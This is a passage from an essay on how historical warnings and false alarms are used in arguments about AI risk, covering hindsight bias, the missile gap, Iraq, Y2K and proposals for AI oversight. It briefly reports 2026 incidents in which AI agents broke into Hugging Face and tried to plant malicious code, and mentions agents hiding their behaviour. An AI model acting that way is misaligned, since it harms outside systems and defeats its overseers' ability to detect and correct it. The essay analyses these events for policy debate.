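Suppose institutions receive 100 warnings of disaster, 10 of which are correct, and ignore 90, including 9 of the correct ones. If all ten disasters happen, a historian who investigates them will find an ignored warning behind nine. If heeding the tenth warning prevents that disaster, the historian will find an ignored warning behind all nine that happened. Yet only 9 of the 90 ignored warnings were correct. That is 10%, the same proportion as among all the warnings, so in this example, knowing that an institution ignored a warning doesn't help us judge whether it was correct.

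If a is the share of true warnings that institutions ignore and b is the share of false ones, then

chance that an ignored warning is true = 0.1a / (0.1a + 0.9b)

Histories of disasters provide evidence about how often institutions ignore true warnings, but almost none about how often they ignore false ones. Suppose institutions received ten true warnings, each followed by a disaster, and 90 false ones. If they ignored 90% of the true warnings but only 10% of the false ones, half of all ignored warnings would be true, and institutions would be remarkably bad at telling the two apart. But a historian studying the ten disasters would find nine ignored warnings whether institutions had ignored 10% of the false warnings or 90%.

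To learn the real rates, researchers would need a list of every warning that reached one type of institution over a set period, compiled before anyone knew the outcomes. For each warning, they would record what it predicted and by when, who received it, what the institution did and how much that cost. Years later, people who had not seen the responses would judge which warnings had come true. They would also have to add disasters that nobody had predicted. Amy Zegart's count of 340 recommendations on American intelligence comes fairly close, but a recommendation isn't a prediction, so nobody can score it as true or false.

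How the cases were selected matters less when a case is used to show how something can go wrong. The Mark 14 torpedo alone proves that a test instrument can share the fault it is supposed to detect, but it does not show how often this happens.

### Fischhoff's experiments on hindsight

People who know how an event ended tend to think the ending was more predictable than it was. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated this hindsight bias with three experiments in a 1975 paper, which a medical journal reprinted as *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003).

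In the first experiment, several hundred students in Israel read short passages about unfamiliar events, such as the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. They then estimated the probability of four possible outcomes. One group learned nothing about the result. Fischhoff told each of four other groups that a different outcome had happened, so he deceived most of them. In one run of the Gurkha test, students who had not been told the result gave the British a 34% chance of victory on average, while those told that the British had won gave them 57%. In all 24 comparisons of this kind, students who had been told that an outcome happened rated it as more likely than those told nothing, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

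The students also changed their minds about which facts mattered. One sentence in the passage explained that British officers had learned caution only after sharp defeats. Students who believed the British had won rated that sentence's relevance at 5.8 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.3 among those who weren't told the result.

In the second experiment, 80 students were told an outcome and asked to answer as if they did not know it. Their estimates for that outcome were still 9.2 points higher than those of people who had not been told. In the third, students guessed how others without the outcome had answered, and those who had been told an outcome overestimated by 8.7 points.

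Members of an inquiry, like the students in the third experiment, must work out how a situation looked to people who did not know what was coming. Trying to be fair is unlikely to be enough. Fischhoff's retrospective, *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), reports that warning people about the bias has no discernible effect, although helping them to reconstruct past perspectives might. An inquiry could do this by giving outside experts only the documents that existed beforehand and asking what they would have expected. This would work for an obscure accident but not for Pearl Harbor, because the experts would already know what happened.

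People also misremember their own forecasts, which makes memoirs less reliable. Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked people to estimate the chances of various events during President Nixon's 1972 visits to China and the Soviet Union, and later asked them to recall their estimates. The participants remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to events they thought had happened. The French intelligence veterans whose claims Ernest May doubted may therefore have been sincere.

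Later attempts to repeat the 1975 experiments have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of replications, lists one success and two failures. In the successful replication, Chen and colleagues (2021) found a moderate effect of 0.60 standard deviations among 890 participants. Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, found no clear effect among 431 people in Brazil, with a pooled estimate of 0.12. The failures may not be independent, since both studies also measured depressive symptoms and described the result in nearly the same words. Rubin quotes a 2026 paper by Hartmut Blank and colleagues, who concluded that researchers had overestimated how general the bias is. Hindsight bias is probably real, but its strength seems to vary a lot with the task.

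Even at its full size, a hindsight bias of about ten points is too small to excuse every institution. Hindsight can make an ambiguous report look clear, but some warnings were on record beforehand. Bert Dunn wrote his memo more than a year before the accident at Three Mile Island. Hindsight can still distort our judgment of how alarming the memo should have seemed to a busy colleague.

### The missile gap

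American leaders in the late 1950s took the Soviet missile threat seriously. The Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile in August 1957 and launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, that October. American intelligence agencies then forecast how many such missiles the Soviets would soon have ready to fire, and politicians accused President Eisenhower of letting the country fall behind. John F. Kennedy made this "missile gap" an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign.

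| Forecast | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Air Force intelligence in late 1957, for 1960 | 500 missiles | 2 by the end of 1960 |
| CIA in early 1960, for the end of 1960 | 36 missiles | 2 |
| National estimate of about the same time, for mid-1961 | 140–200 missiles on launchers | About 4 launchers |

The first two forecasts and the count of two missiles come from the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*, which adds that the Soviet Union never had more of these missiles deployed than the United States. The third forecast is in the Office of the Historian's *National Intelligence Estimate*. According to a later estimate, also published by that office, the Soviet Union had deployed its first type of intercontinental missile on only four launchers at one site.

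Analysts could see very little of the Soviet Union, so they estimated its missile force largely from what its factories could produce at a rate the analysts considered orderly. But the Soviet missile was too big and clumsy to deploy widely, and Soviet leaders decided to wait for a better one. In April 1960 a working group of American intelligence officers reported that the test range at Tyuratam was the only operational site, but official estimates stayed far too high for more than a year. In September 1961, with the help of satellite photographs, the agencies cut their figure to between 10 and 25 launchers. *NIE 11–8/1–61* (1961) said the new estimate stood on "firmer ground than any previous estimate", but it was still too high.

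The CIA later played down its responsibility in a draft talking paper, *Intelligence Aspects of the "Missile Gap"* (1968). The paper argued that the estimates had contributed to the crisis but had not caused it, and attributed it instead to the impression Soviet advances had made on everyone, including the estimators. The agency was defending itself, but it had a point about the politicians. The national estimate described a force of more than 200 missiles as unlikely, and the public debate was often less careful.

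The false alarm had much in common with the missed warnings. Analysts relied on a reasonable assumption about the enemy, they had little direct evidence, and contrary evidence took a long time to change the official view. An institution can make these mistakes without being complacent.

### Iraq's missing weapons

In October 2002 American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. The United States and its allies invaded in March 2003. The Iraq Survey Group, the team that searched the country afterwards, found no stockpiles and concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991.

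An earlier failure had pushed analysts towards this mistake. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors discovered that Iraq had been much closer to a nuclear weapon than Western agencies had believed. A British review under Lord Butler, published in July 2004, found that overreaction to previous errors had tended to influence intelligence assessments. In 2002, American agencies were also under heavy criticism for missing the 11 September plot.

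The political scientist Robert Jervis, in *Why Intelligence Fails* (2010), emphasised how plausible it was to believe that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. Saddam Hussein had built such weapons before, used chemical ones and hidden his programmes from inspectors. Analysts therefore took a lack of evidence as a sign that he was hiding them again. This made their belief very hard to disprove, like the Israeli "concept" in 1973, but it exaggerated the danger rather than understating it.

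Some officials objected. The State Department's intelligence bureau did not accept that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme, and experts at the Energy Department doubted that aluminium tubes Iraq had tried to buy were meant for enriching uranium. United Nations inspectors returned in November 2002 and made hundreds of visits without finding stockpiles. American leaders discounted the inspectors' results, much as the Admiralty had discounted those of the coal convoys.

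It is unclear how much the assessment contributed to the war, since several senior American officials had wanted to remove Saddam for years. But the case is still strong evidence against the view that institutions should simply take warnings more seriously. Leaders at the highest level believed the warning about Iraq and acted on it, and the war killed more than 100,000 Iraqi civilians.

### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

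Two prominent mistakes do not show that false alarms are common. The European Environment Agency has tried to find out how common they are for health and environmental hazards, where critics often accuse governments of regulating imaginary risks. It published two collections of cases, both called *Late lessons from early warnings*. While preparing the first (2001), its editors asked industry representatives for examples of precautions that had proved unnecessary, but received none they thought suitable. Every case in that volume was a missed warning. The agency counted five accounts of precautionary action among the 34 case studies in the second (2013).

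The second volume also included a study of false alarms. Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, collected 88 cases that critics had described as overregulation. They accepted a case as genuine only if it met two criteria. Regulators must have suspected a risk and taken measures against it, and later evidence must have given at least "high confidence", which they set at 67% or more, that the suspected risk was not there. Their table sorts the cases as follows:

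| Verdict | Cases |
|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 |
| Evidence still uncertain or disputed | 32 |
| Nobody regulated the alleged risk | 11 |
| Critics had considered only part of the risk | 7 |
| The precaution created a risk of its own | 6 |
| Genuine false alarm | 4 |

The four were mass vaccination against swine flu, warning labels on the sweetener saccharin, restrictions on irradiated food, and extra planting of maize in 1971 to make up for a crop disease that did much less damage than expected.

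Hansen and Tickner concluded that false alarms are few compared with missed warnings. Their study cannot establish that, because neither set of cases was chosen at random. Critics chose the 88 alleged false alarms, most of which came from a handful of books and reports, and the European Environment Agency chose the missed warnings. A fair comparison would start with a random sample of regulations and of decisions not to regulate.

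The criteria also make a low count of false alarms likely. If all 32 disputed risks turned out not to exist, and regulators had acted on every one, the count would rise from 4 to 36. The study also leaves out false alarms that regulators resisted. After a 1998 paper suggested a link between the combined measles, mumps and rubella vaccine and autism, many British parents refused the vaccine, but the scare does not count because no government banned it. This rule makes sense for a study of regulation, but it leaves out some of the harm that false warnings can do.

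In *Regulatory False Positives*, Cox (2007) challenged how an earlier version of the study by Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007) classified risks as real. He argued that they had treated deliberately cautious regulatory assumptions as true values and statistical associations as proven causes, so a nonexistent risk could be classified as real. The study's list gives him some support, since it counts the flavouring monosodium glutamate as a real risk, while the American food regulator regards it as generally safe. But the list also includes acid rain, damage to the ozone layer and lung cancer from second-hand smoke, which were clearly real even though critics had called them exaggerated. The study is therefore good evidence that complaints of overregulation are often wrong, but it does not reliably show how often regulators overreact.

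The swine flu case shows how an earlier failure can distort a decision about the next threat. In January 1976 a new strain resembling the deadly influenza of 1918 infected soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey, and one of them died. In 1957 and 1968, vaccines had come too late to prevent much illness, and officials did not want to be late again. President Ford asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate the whole country. The epidemic never came, and the government stopped the programme in December because of a link between the vaccine and Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease. About 40 million people had been vaccinated by then.

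### The year 2000 problem

An effective response can make a true warning look like a false alarm. Many older computer programs stored only the last two digits of a year, so they would read 2000 as 1900 and might fail or produce wrong results. Companies and governments spent heavily on repairs in the late 1990s. Common estimates put the cost at about $100 billion in the United States and at least $300 billion worldwide, though nobody kept a reliable count. Some of the money went on new equipment that firms would soon have bought anyway. When 1 January 2000 passed with few serious failures, many people decided that experts had invented the danger.

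Countries and businesses that did much less to prepare for the Year 2000 computer bug, including Italy and many small businesses, also had few problems. The Australian economist John Quiggin argued that for many systems, waiting and repairing whatever broke would have been cheaper.

The comparison is imperfect, though, because countries that started late depended less on computers and could use software that manufacturers had already corrected for everyone else. Better evidence comes from before the date. When Chrysler set the clocks forward at one of its car plants as a test, the security system locked and no one could get out, according to the company's chairman. Some uncorrected errors also did harm. A hospital computer in Sheffield miscalculated the ages of pregnant women, and more than 150 of them were wrongly told that they had a low risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome.

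The work was more clearly needed on some systems than on others, so it is misleading to judge the effort as a whole. The danger was real for banks, telephone networks and other large systems in which one error could spread, and much of the work on them was probably necessary. Quiggin's case is strong for small, isolated systems that staff could repair in a day.

### Munich, Korea and Vietnam

Even a well-documented case may be a bad guide to a different situation. In *Analogies at War* (1992), the political scientist Yuen Foong Khong studied how leaders choose and use historical comparisons, focusing on the American decisions in 1965 to bomb North Vietnam and send large numbers of troops to the South.

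Khong argued that historical analogies help leaders define a situation, judge the stakes, find a remedy, and assess the remedy's chances of success, morality and dangers. For American leaders deciding what to do in Vietnam, "Munich", the 1938 agreement that gave Hitler part of Czechoslovakia, implied that giving way would lead to a larger war. Korea had more influence on the details of their decisions. The United States had saved South Korea from the communist invasion of 1950, which suggested that intervention was right and could succeed. But China had entered that war when American troops approached its border. In Khong's account, this memory explains why President Johnson rejected the heaviest bombing plans and increased the pressure gradually.

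Sceptics think leaders decide first and then choose an analogy to persuade the public. Khong answered that officials also used analogies in private, and that the comparison with the Korean War helps explain why they chose limited force in Vietnam over withdrawal or a much larger attack. This is good evidence that the analogy influenced the decision, though Johnson also had domestic reasons to avoid both extremes.

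George Ball, the under secretary of state, pointed out in October 1964 that Vietnam differed from Korea. South Korea had a stable government, the United Nations had authorised the war, and the North had invaded openly. Ball thought France's defeat in Vietnam in 1954 was a better comparison. He did not persuade his colleagues. Khong found that policymakers tended to pick analogies for their surface resemblance and to keep them even after someone pointed out important differences.

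Richard Neustadt and Ernest May offered a procedure for avoiding this in *Thinking in Time* (1986). Before discussing what to do, officials should separate what they know about the present situation from what is unclear and what they presume. They should then write down how the present resembles and differs from any past case that comes to mind. Neustadt and May also recommended a question that Russell Alexander, a public health expert, raised at a March 1976 meeting on the swine flu vaccine. He asked what new evidence would persuade the committee to stockpile the vaccine and delay giving it. Hansen and Tickner report that, according to the minutes, the committee never really discussed stockpiling.

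The procedure takes little effort and makes people state their assumptions, but it does not settle how much each difference matters. In June 1965 McGeorge Bundy, Johnson's national security adviser, wrote a memo comparing the American position in Vietnam with the French one in 1954. He listed the differences carefully and concluded that the analogy was poor. Someone who already favours a policy can always find enough differences to dismiss an unwelcome precedent, so an opponent of the policy should draw up a list too.

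Historians themselves are wary of forecasting. Jill Lepore, whom Harvard FAS's *Jill Lepore on history, dangers of 'the artificial state'* quotes, writes that "nobody should trust historians to make predictions". A precedent is more useful for finding weak points to check, and these questions help to test one:

- Did someone choose the case because it ended badly, and what happened after similar warnings elsewhere?
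- What did the warning predict, and does a document from before the event prove it?
- Did the institution fail to receive the warning, believe it, decide or act, and could the present institution fail in the same way?
- What would it have cost to act on every warning that looked equally credible at the time?
- Which difference between the two situations would matter most to someone who rejects the comparison?
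- What new evidence would make the person citing the precedent give it up?

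## How precedents are used in arguments about AI

Most writers who cite historical failures in arguments about AI want governments or companies to act sooner. Others use history to argue that technologies spread slowly, or that people have often panicked over nothing. Both groups choose which cases to cite, so the strength of each comparison depends on how closely the details of the case match those of AI.

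### Failures of imagination

In an April 2026 letter to the Guardian, Peregrine Rand applied two precedents to AI: Marc Bloch's account of the French defeat and the dismissal of aircraft attributed to Marshal Foch. The comparison implies that leaders trained on older technologies cannot picture what a new one will do.

Foch's remark adds little, because there is no good evidence that he made it. Bloch's testimony is much better evidence, but the officers he described could imagine tanks. The French misjudged where the main attack would come and how fast it would move. The mistake about speed is probably more useful for thinking about AI. A company or ministry could run an exercise to measure how long it would take to notice a misbehaving AI system and shut it down, then compare that with how quickly the system could do damage.

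Bratrud (2025), in *You're not ready for the AI revolution*, compared today's politicians with the "sleepwalkers" who led Europe into war in 1914 after ignoring the risks or making light of them. The word comes from the title of a 2012 book by the historian Christopher Clark. In Clark's account, however, the statesmen watched their rivals closely and took risks partly because they feared falling behind, though they failed to grasp how terrible the resulting war would be. On that reading, 1914 is at least as much a warning about racing a rival as about complacency.

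### A weekly council for scattered warnings

In *Warning lights on AI are blinking again* (Oman Observer, August 2026), Jen Easterly, who led the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency from 2021 to 2025, compared that summer's AI incidents with the warnings before 11 September 2001. The incidents involved AI agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out many steps on their own. One Anthropic agent had tried to plant malicious code, and a group of OpenAI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

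Easterly argues that the signs of a disaster are often visible, but nobody puts them together in a way that prompts action. Besides 2001, she cites Challenger, the 2008 financial crisis and the 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident. She proposes that technical leaders from the AI companies meet senior intelligence and security officials every week. They would review incidents, near misses and new capabilities, including those of foreign developers, and consider the most dangerous plausible explanation. A classified assessment would then go to one senior White House official, who could order government testing, convene an emergency response or take the matter to the president.

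The American government already had something like this council in 2001. Richard Clarke, the White House counterterrorism coordinator, chaired a group of security agencies, and on 5 July he also called in officials from the aviation, immigration and customs services. Those officials later told the 9/11 Commission that they had been instructed not to pass on the threat information, and took this to mean that they could not warn their field offices. A classified weekly assessment could easily create the same problem. Clarke's group also could not discuss the two al-Qaeda members in San Diego because CIA officers had not shared their names, and any council would be similarly limited to what its members shared.

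The fault in 2026 was also rather different. By Easterly's own account, OpenAI took several days to realise that its agents were responsible for the break-in, so a council meeting that week would have had no information from the company to piece together. That September, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argued in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*, published by AI as Normal Technology, that known methods of restricting agents would have prevented the incident and that OpenAI had not used them. If they are right, the company failed to take a familiar precaution, and a better overall picture would not have helped much.

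Senior officials had also heard general warnings for years. IT Brew's *CISA chief Jen Easterly warns AI is outpacing US's ability to regulate* (2023) reports that Easterly told a security conference AI might become the "most powerful weapon of our time". A day earlier, President Biden and his staff had met the heads of AI companies to discuss potential harms.

The best part of Easterly's plan is the single accountable official, since British air defence benefited from having one person with authority over the remedy. But the powers she lists don't include delaying a model's release or making a company disclose an incident, and she stresses that the council would need no new law. The companies would therefore decide what to report about their own products, and in aviation, pilots would not report their mistakes until they were offered leniency.

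Her evidence that rival companies will cooperate comes from the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, a CISA programme for sharing threat information. According to FedScoop's *CISA official* (2024), the collaborative ran two exercises on AI security incidents in 2024 and was preparing a guide to handling them. Companies are usually more willing to share information in an exercise than during an incident that embarrasses them. CISA has also weakened since then. Mother Jones' *It feels like everything is breaking, and it's not even hackers* (2026) reports that the agency has lost more than 1,000 employees since the start of the Trump administration. Lawfare reports that the president's budget would cut $3 million from the White House office that coordinates cyber policy and hold it at 85 full-time staff.

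A weekly search for the most dangerous plausible explanation would also produce false alarms. In November 2026 Americans suffered a run of failures in air traffic, banking and email systems, and many people, including the director of national intelligence, suspected a common cause. Senator Mark Warner blamed the rush to repair software flaws that AI had uncovered. Mother Jones found only one outage that had been publicly and explicitly linked to AI, in an internal system at the National Security Agency. Microsoft attributed its failure to a network upgrade, and JPMorgan Chase blamed a software bug. A common cause may still prove right, but the episode shows how readily people connect events that happen close together. Easterly partly allows for false alarms by asking the council to record the evidence against each scenario.

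Others have drawn a different lesson from the September 11 attacks. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* belongs to a series modelled on the CIA's Red Cell, a unit the agency set up after the attacks to challenge its own assumptions. Easterly's council would bring people together to form a shared assessment, while a red cell works separately and challenges that assessment. The watchlist failure supports the case for better information sharing, and Israel's "concept" supports the case for organised dissent, though organised dissent did not protect Israel from the 2023 attack.

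### Four mechanisms of drift

Barkett and colleagues make the most systematic comparison. They identify four mechanisms behind Challenger, Three Mile Island and the 737 MAX, and find a counterpart to each in AI companies:

| Mechanism | How it works | Main past case | Claimed counterpart in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production pressure | Safety checks look like delay, and those who urge caution must prove their case | Challenger | Competition between companies, and between the United States and China |
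| False assurance from prior success | People take the absence of disaster as proof of safety | Challenger | Good test scores and releases without visible harm |
| Structural secrecy | Hierarchy and specialisation keep information from those who could act on it | Three Mile Island | Safety researchers' concerns that may not reach the people deciding on a release |
| Erosion of independent oversight | A regulator comes to trust the company and stops checking | 737 MAX | Companies that write, run and enforce their own safety rules |

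The evidence for the last row is the strongest, because the companies publish the rules and say who applies them. The evidence for production pressure is weaker. Barkett and colleagues claim that the burden of proof has shifted towards those arguing for caution, as it did at NASA. But the works they cite for this include a 2014 book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom and a 2016 theoretical model of an AI race, neither of which can show how a company decides on a release today. In the NASA case, by contrast, Robert Lund of Thiokol described this shift under oath.

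The public resignations of researchers such as Jan Leike, who led a safety team at OpenAI and said the company put products first, have been cited as evidence of structural secrecy, but they suggest a different fault. When a senior researcher argues with the leadership and then leaves, the leaders have probably heard the warning and rejected it, whereas the NASA officials with final authority did not know of Thiokol's objection to launching Challenger.

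The three past cases are also less alike than Barkett and colleagues suggest. They say that in each one people raised concerns through proper channels and were overruled through proper processes. That is true of Challenger on the night before the launch, but at Babcock & Wilcox two departments left Bert Dunn's proposal undecided, and nobody overruled him. An independent safety office might have helped at Thiokol, while Babcock & Wilcox mainly needed a deadline and a named person to answer Dunn's memo.

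Production pressure is also a poor predictor of disaster by itself, because airlines and chipmakers face it too and most of them have not had one. Barkett and colleagues accept that their cases show how drift works but cannot show how often it ends in failure. They admit several other limits:

- They have no direct proof that drift is under way in AI companies, and the same evidence would fit organisations that are learning under pressure. They suggest that the direction of successive policy revisions might separate the two.
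- Engineers could measure the erosion of an O-ring, but often nobody can tell whether a model's odd behaviour is a fault.
- AI companies know far more about these dangers than NASA or Boeing did at a comparable stage, and employ many people to study them.
- The argument treats companies and states as if they behaved alike.

On the third point, they answer that awareness does not prevent drift if the organisation stays the same, though they concede that this is easier to assert than to verify. NASA lost the shuttle Columbia years after the Challenger inquiry, which gives their answer some support.

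Their recommendations address these mechanisms of complacency. A company's safety staff should be able to delay a release without their managers overruling them, and should report their findings outside the company. Anyone who raises a safety objection should get a written reply. Before each release, staff should describe a plausible chain of decisions leading to failure. Each new generation of models should need its own evidence of safety, and developers should have to justify widening a release but not stopping one. Outside evaluators should have access and funding that don't depend on the developer, and the industry should have anonymous incident reporting and a public investigator, as aviation does.

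Most of these proposals would be sensible even if the analogy were weak. Writing a reply takes little effort, and requiring one would have forced Babcock & Wilcox to answer Dunn. Requiring positive evidence of safety before each release is more burdensome. On the eve of Challenger's launch, it would have meant a delay of hours or days, but nobody knows how to demonstrate that a general-purpose model is safe in every use. A strict requirement could block useful models indefinitely, so someone would have to say in advance what evidence would be enough, as Hugh Dowding did for radar.

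### Recognising a justified warner

*Warnings* (2017), by the former White House officials Richard Clarke and R. P. Eddy, is about how to recognise whom to listen to. Clarke's own warnings about al-Qaeda had little effect before September 2001. The book calls the people worth listening to Cassandras, after the prophetess in Greek myth whom nobody believed. Clarke and Eddy studied people who had been right, including Ivor van Heerden, who warned that a hurricane could flood New Orleans, and Harry Markopolos, who repeatedly reported Bernard Madoff's investment fraud to regulators.

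They used these cases to draw up questions about a warning, the person who gives it, the people who must act on it, and its critics. A warning deserves attention if its author has proven expertise and argues from data. People tend to wrongly dismiss a warning when nothing like the predicted event has happened before, when responsibility is spread among many offices, or when critics have a professional stake in the accepted view.

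Clarke and Eddy then applied the questions to people who were giving warnings at the time. Their chapter on AI centred on Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught researcher who had argued for years that a machine much more intelligent than people could destroy humanity. Another chapter dealt with pandemics, and Covid-19 killed millions of people within five years of the book's publication. This counts in the book's favour, though many specialists had independently predicted a pandemic.

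The warning about AI now has better-qualified supporters. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* notes that Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, left Google in 2023 to speak more freely about the danger, but it criticises journalists for deferring to people in the industry because they build the technology. The criticism is partly right, because building a system teaches people a good deal about how it works but much less about what society will do with it. On leaded petrol, the best evidence against the industry's own expert came from a geochemist. But discounting what builders say about danger makes less sense when the warning runs against their commercial interest, as it usually does for someone who resigns.

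Clarke and Eddy took their criteria from people who had proved right, so their method has the flaw of any study that starts from disasters. The scientists who urged mass vaccination against swine flu in 1976 had expertise, laboratory data and a credible mechanism, so they would probably have met these criteria, although the epidemic they feared never came.

The AI warning will be even harder to check against events. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher whom Prospect cites, puts the chance that AI wipes out humanity within a decade at more than 10%. If the true figure were 10%, humanity would survive the decade nine times in ten, so survival would be only weak evidence against his estimate. Governments need forecasts of smaller, earlier events, such as particular kinds of accident by particular dates, to learn whose judgement to trust.

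### Waiting for a disaster

Some people who accept the danger from AI think nothing will change until something goes badly wrong. *Warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse*, an essay on an effective altruism forum, concludes that people tend not to act without a warning shot. It cites its author's habit of eating pizza several times a week, which lasted until a blood test gave alarming results. Others make the same point with Chernobyl, the Hindenburg and Sputnik, but those shocks had very different effects.

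The explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear plant in April 1986 is the best example of a disaster leading to reform. Within five months governments had agreed treaties on reporting nuclear accidents and helping one another, and the Soviet Union modified its other reactors of the same type. But there had been earlier warnings about that design. A reactor near Leningrad suffered serious fuel damage in 1975, and tests in Lithuania in 1983 showed that lowering the control rods could briefly increase power. Officials knew about the control rod problem and had not corrected it.

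The fire that destroyed the German airship Hindenburg in May 1937 killed 36 people and ended passenger travel by airship. Earlier crashes had killed more people, including 73 on the American airship Akron in 1933, but newsreel cameras filmed the Hindenburg burning. The public abandoned airships instead of making them safer with helium, which does not burn, although aeroplanes would probably have replaced them soon anyway. An AI disaster with vivid pictures could likewise produce a reaction that had little to do with how much harm it did.

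People who hope that a shock will bring caution cannot count on it, because a shock can also make a country speed up. Sputnik harmed nobody, but the United States responded by creating NASA and spending heavily on science and education. The shock also fed the false alarm over the missile gap. The investor Marc Andreessen invoked this precedent in January 2025 when he called a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek "AI's Sputnik moment".

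The political scientist Thomas Birkland found in *After Disaster* (1997) that disasters lead to policy mainly when organised groups already have proposals to promote. Congress had argued about oil spills for about fifteen years before the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska in 1989, and it passed a law the following year. Since a disaster can help a prepared proposal get adopted, there is reason to write and test AI rules beforehand, even if one expects no government to adopt them yet.

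Three Mile Island also shows that a shock can bring reform without killing many people. It is less clear whether the break-in at Hugging Face will count as such a shock. In early August 2026, *When It Comes to AI, Why Is 'Out of Control' the Goal?* (The National Interest) complained that barely anyone had treated the break-in as a scandal. By mid-September, Kapoor and Narayanan thought the public reaction had been fierce. Both accounts may have been right, since many more details came out in between.

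### Slow technologies and adaptable institutions

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor set out the main historical case against drastic action. They distinguish progress in AI methods from the slower work of turning those methods into products and getting people to change how they work. Even as electric generators spread, productivity figures didn't show the gains until nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison's first central power station, because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings and retrain their workers. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take decades too, which would give institutions time to adapt. They note that 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but that it accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours.

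Precedents are also used to answer the argument from competition. American steamboat, mining, meatpacking and clothing companies all once competed by cutting corners on safety, and in each industry this race ended when regulation made companies bear the cost of their accidents. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) adds that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable.

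These examples show that regulation can work, but it usually came after the kind of deaths that people warning about AI want to prevent. Boiler explosions on American steamboats killed more than 2,000 people before Congress passed an effective inspection law in 1852. Its first attempt, in 1838, had done little. New York rewrote its factory laws after the Triangle clothing factory fire of 1911 killed 146 workers.

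Electrification is also better evidence about benefits than about harm. Nageswaran (2026) reports in *Do humans know when to stop?* an argument by the Financial Times columnist John Burn-Murdoch that AI can be dangerous long before it is reliable enough to be useful. If each attempt at a cyberattack has an independent 50% chance of success, at least one of ten attempts will succeed 99.9% of the time. But an AI worker that gets each of ten steps right 95% of the time will complete the job only about 60% of the time. The slow spread of AI through offices and hospitals is therefore weak evidence of how soon it could help an attacker.

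Critics have challenged the argument on other grounds. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes six of its theses, including the claims that advanced AI will spread slowly and that progress has strict speed limits. The blogger oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, accepts that the labour market may still be recognisable in 2035, but thinks AI might transform human life more than any earlier technology. Change can be both gradual and profound, as it was with electricity, so the disagreement is partly about what "normal" means.

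Narayanan and Kapoor revised part of their position after the incidents of 2026. They wrote in AI as Normal Technology that they had paid too little attention to risks during development and testing, had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and had underestimated how quickly AI could improve in particular fields such as cybersecurity. The concession is substantial because their 2025 essay had treated the speed of progress in methods as largely irrelevant, on the grounds that harm would come mainly from widespread use. The OpenAI agents were still being tested when they broke into Hugging Face, so slow adoption could not have prevented the break-in.

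Kapoor and Narayanan have kept their wider argument. In a 2026 interview with Persuasion, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan still expected AI's effects to unfold over decades. He and Kapoor also see the incidents as support for their view that problems will show up gradually, because the misbehaving agents attracted wide attention while they were still bad at hiding and far from causing serious harm. Agents that hid successfully would not appear in the record, which weakens that inference. Kapoor and Narayanan leave open whether the public reaction will change what companies do, and call this a test of their approach.

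### AI alarm as an old fear

In CSIS's *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, technology policy specialist James A. Lewis calls fear of AI the latest in a series of panics and says the earlier ones all proved wrong. In 1964 the New Republic announced an age of famine, and in the early 1970s others thought the Earth could not sustain four billion people. It now holds eight billion. Lewis thinks nuclear war, which he accepts as a real threat to humanity, became the model for later imaginary catastrophes. He also attributes the panics to declining faith in democratic government and the large audiences for frightening stories. Prospect similarly traces public belief in the AI threat to a long tradition of tales about intelligent machines.

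This history is a good reason to ask for evidence, and Lewis is right that exaggerated fear can produce bad policy. But an old story can still describe a real danger, and his examples are as selective as any list of ignored warnings. One of them, a 2019 prediction that a pandemic would kill "tens of millions", may not have been a false alarm. Lewis contrasts it with a toll of seven million from Covid-19, but that figure counts only reported deaths. The World Health Organization estimated that about 15 million more people than normal died in 2020 and 2021 alone, and some later estimates for the whole pandemic exceed 20 million. The famine forecasts were wrong partly because governments and foundations, concerned about hunger, had paid to develop new varieties of wheat and rice that raised harvests.

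A list of past predictions of human extinction could also never include a correct one, because nobody would be left to write it. Such a list shows that people often predict the end of the world on poor grounds, but it provides little evidence about any particular technology, as Lewis's own exception for nuclear weapons implies.

People still make this argument after the events of 2026. CEPA's *Mythos danger false alarm* attacks American restrictions on two Anthropic models and denies that AI threatens humanity's existence. It contrasts AI with missiles and chemical weapons, which real events have shown to be dangerous. Asking for evidence before restricting a product is reasonable, and the government could have published more of its evidence. But a rule that counts only harm that has already happened is close to Kehoe's rule on leaded petrol. For AI, such a rule also works only if the first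 serious case is small enough to learn from.

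## What AI companies and governments did when warned, 2025 to 2026

In 2026, AI agents broke into other organisations' computer systems while the companies that made the agents were testing them. Jen Easterly, writing in the Oman Observer, judged that none of that summer's incidents had done serious harm. They were near misses, and the companies' responses can now be compared with those of the older institutions.

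Most of the detailed evidence concerns OpenAI, which published a long account of its own incident. Outsiders can find fewer mistakes at a company that discloses less, so the record is a poor basis for ranking the companies.

### What experts and companies believed

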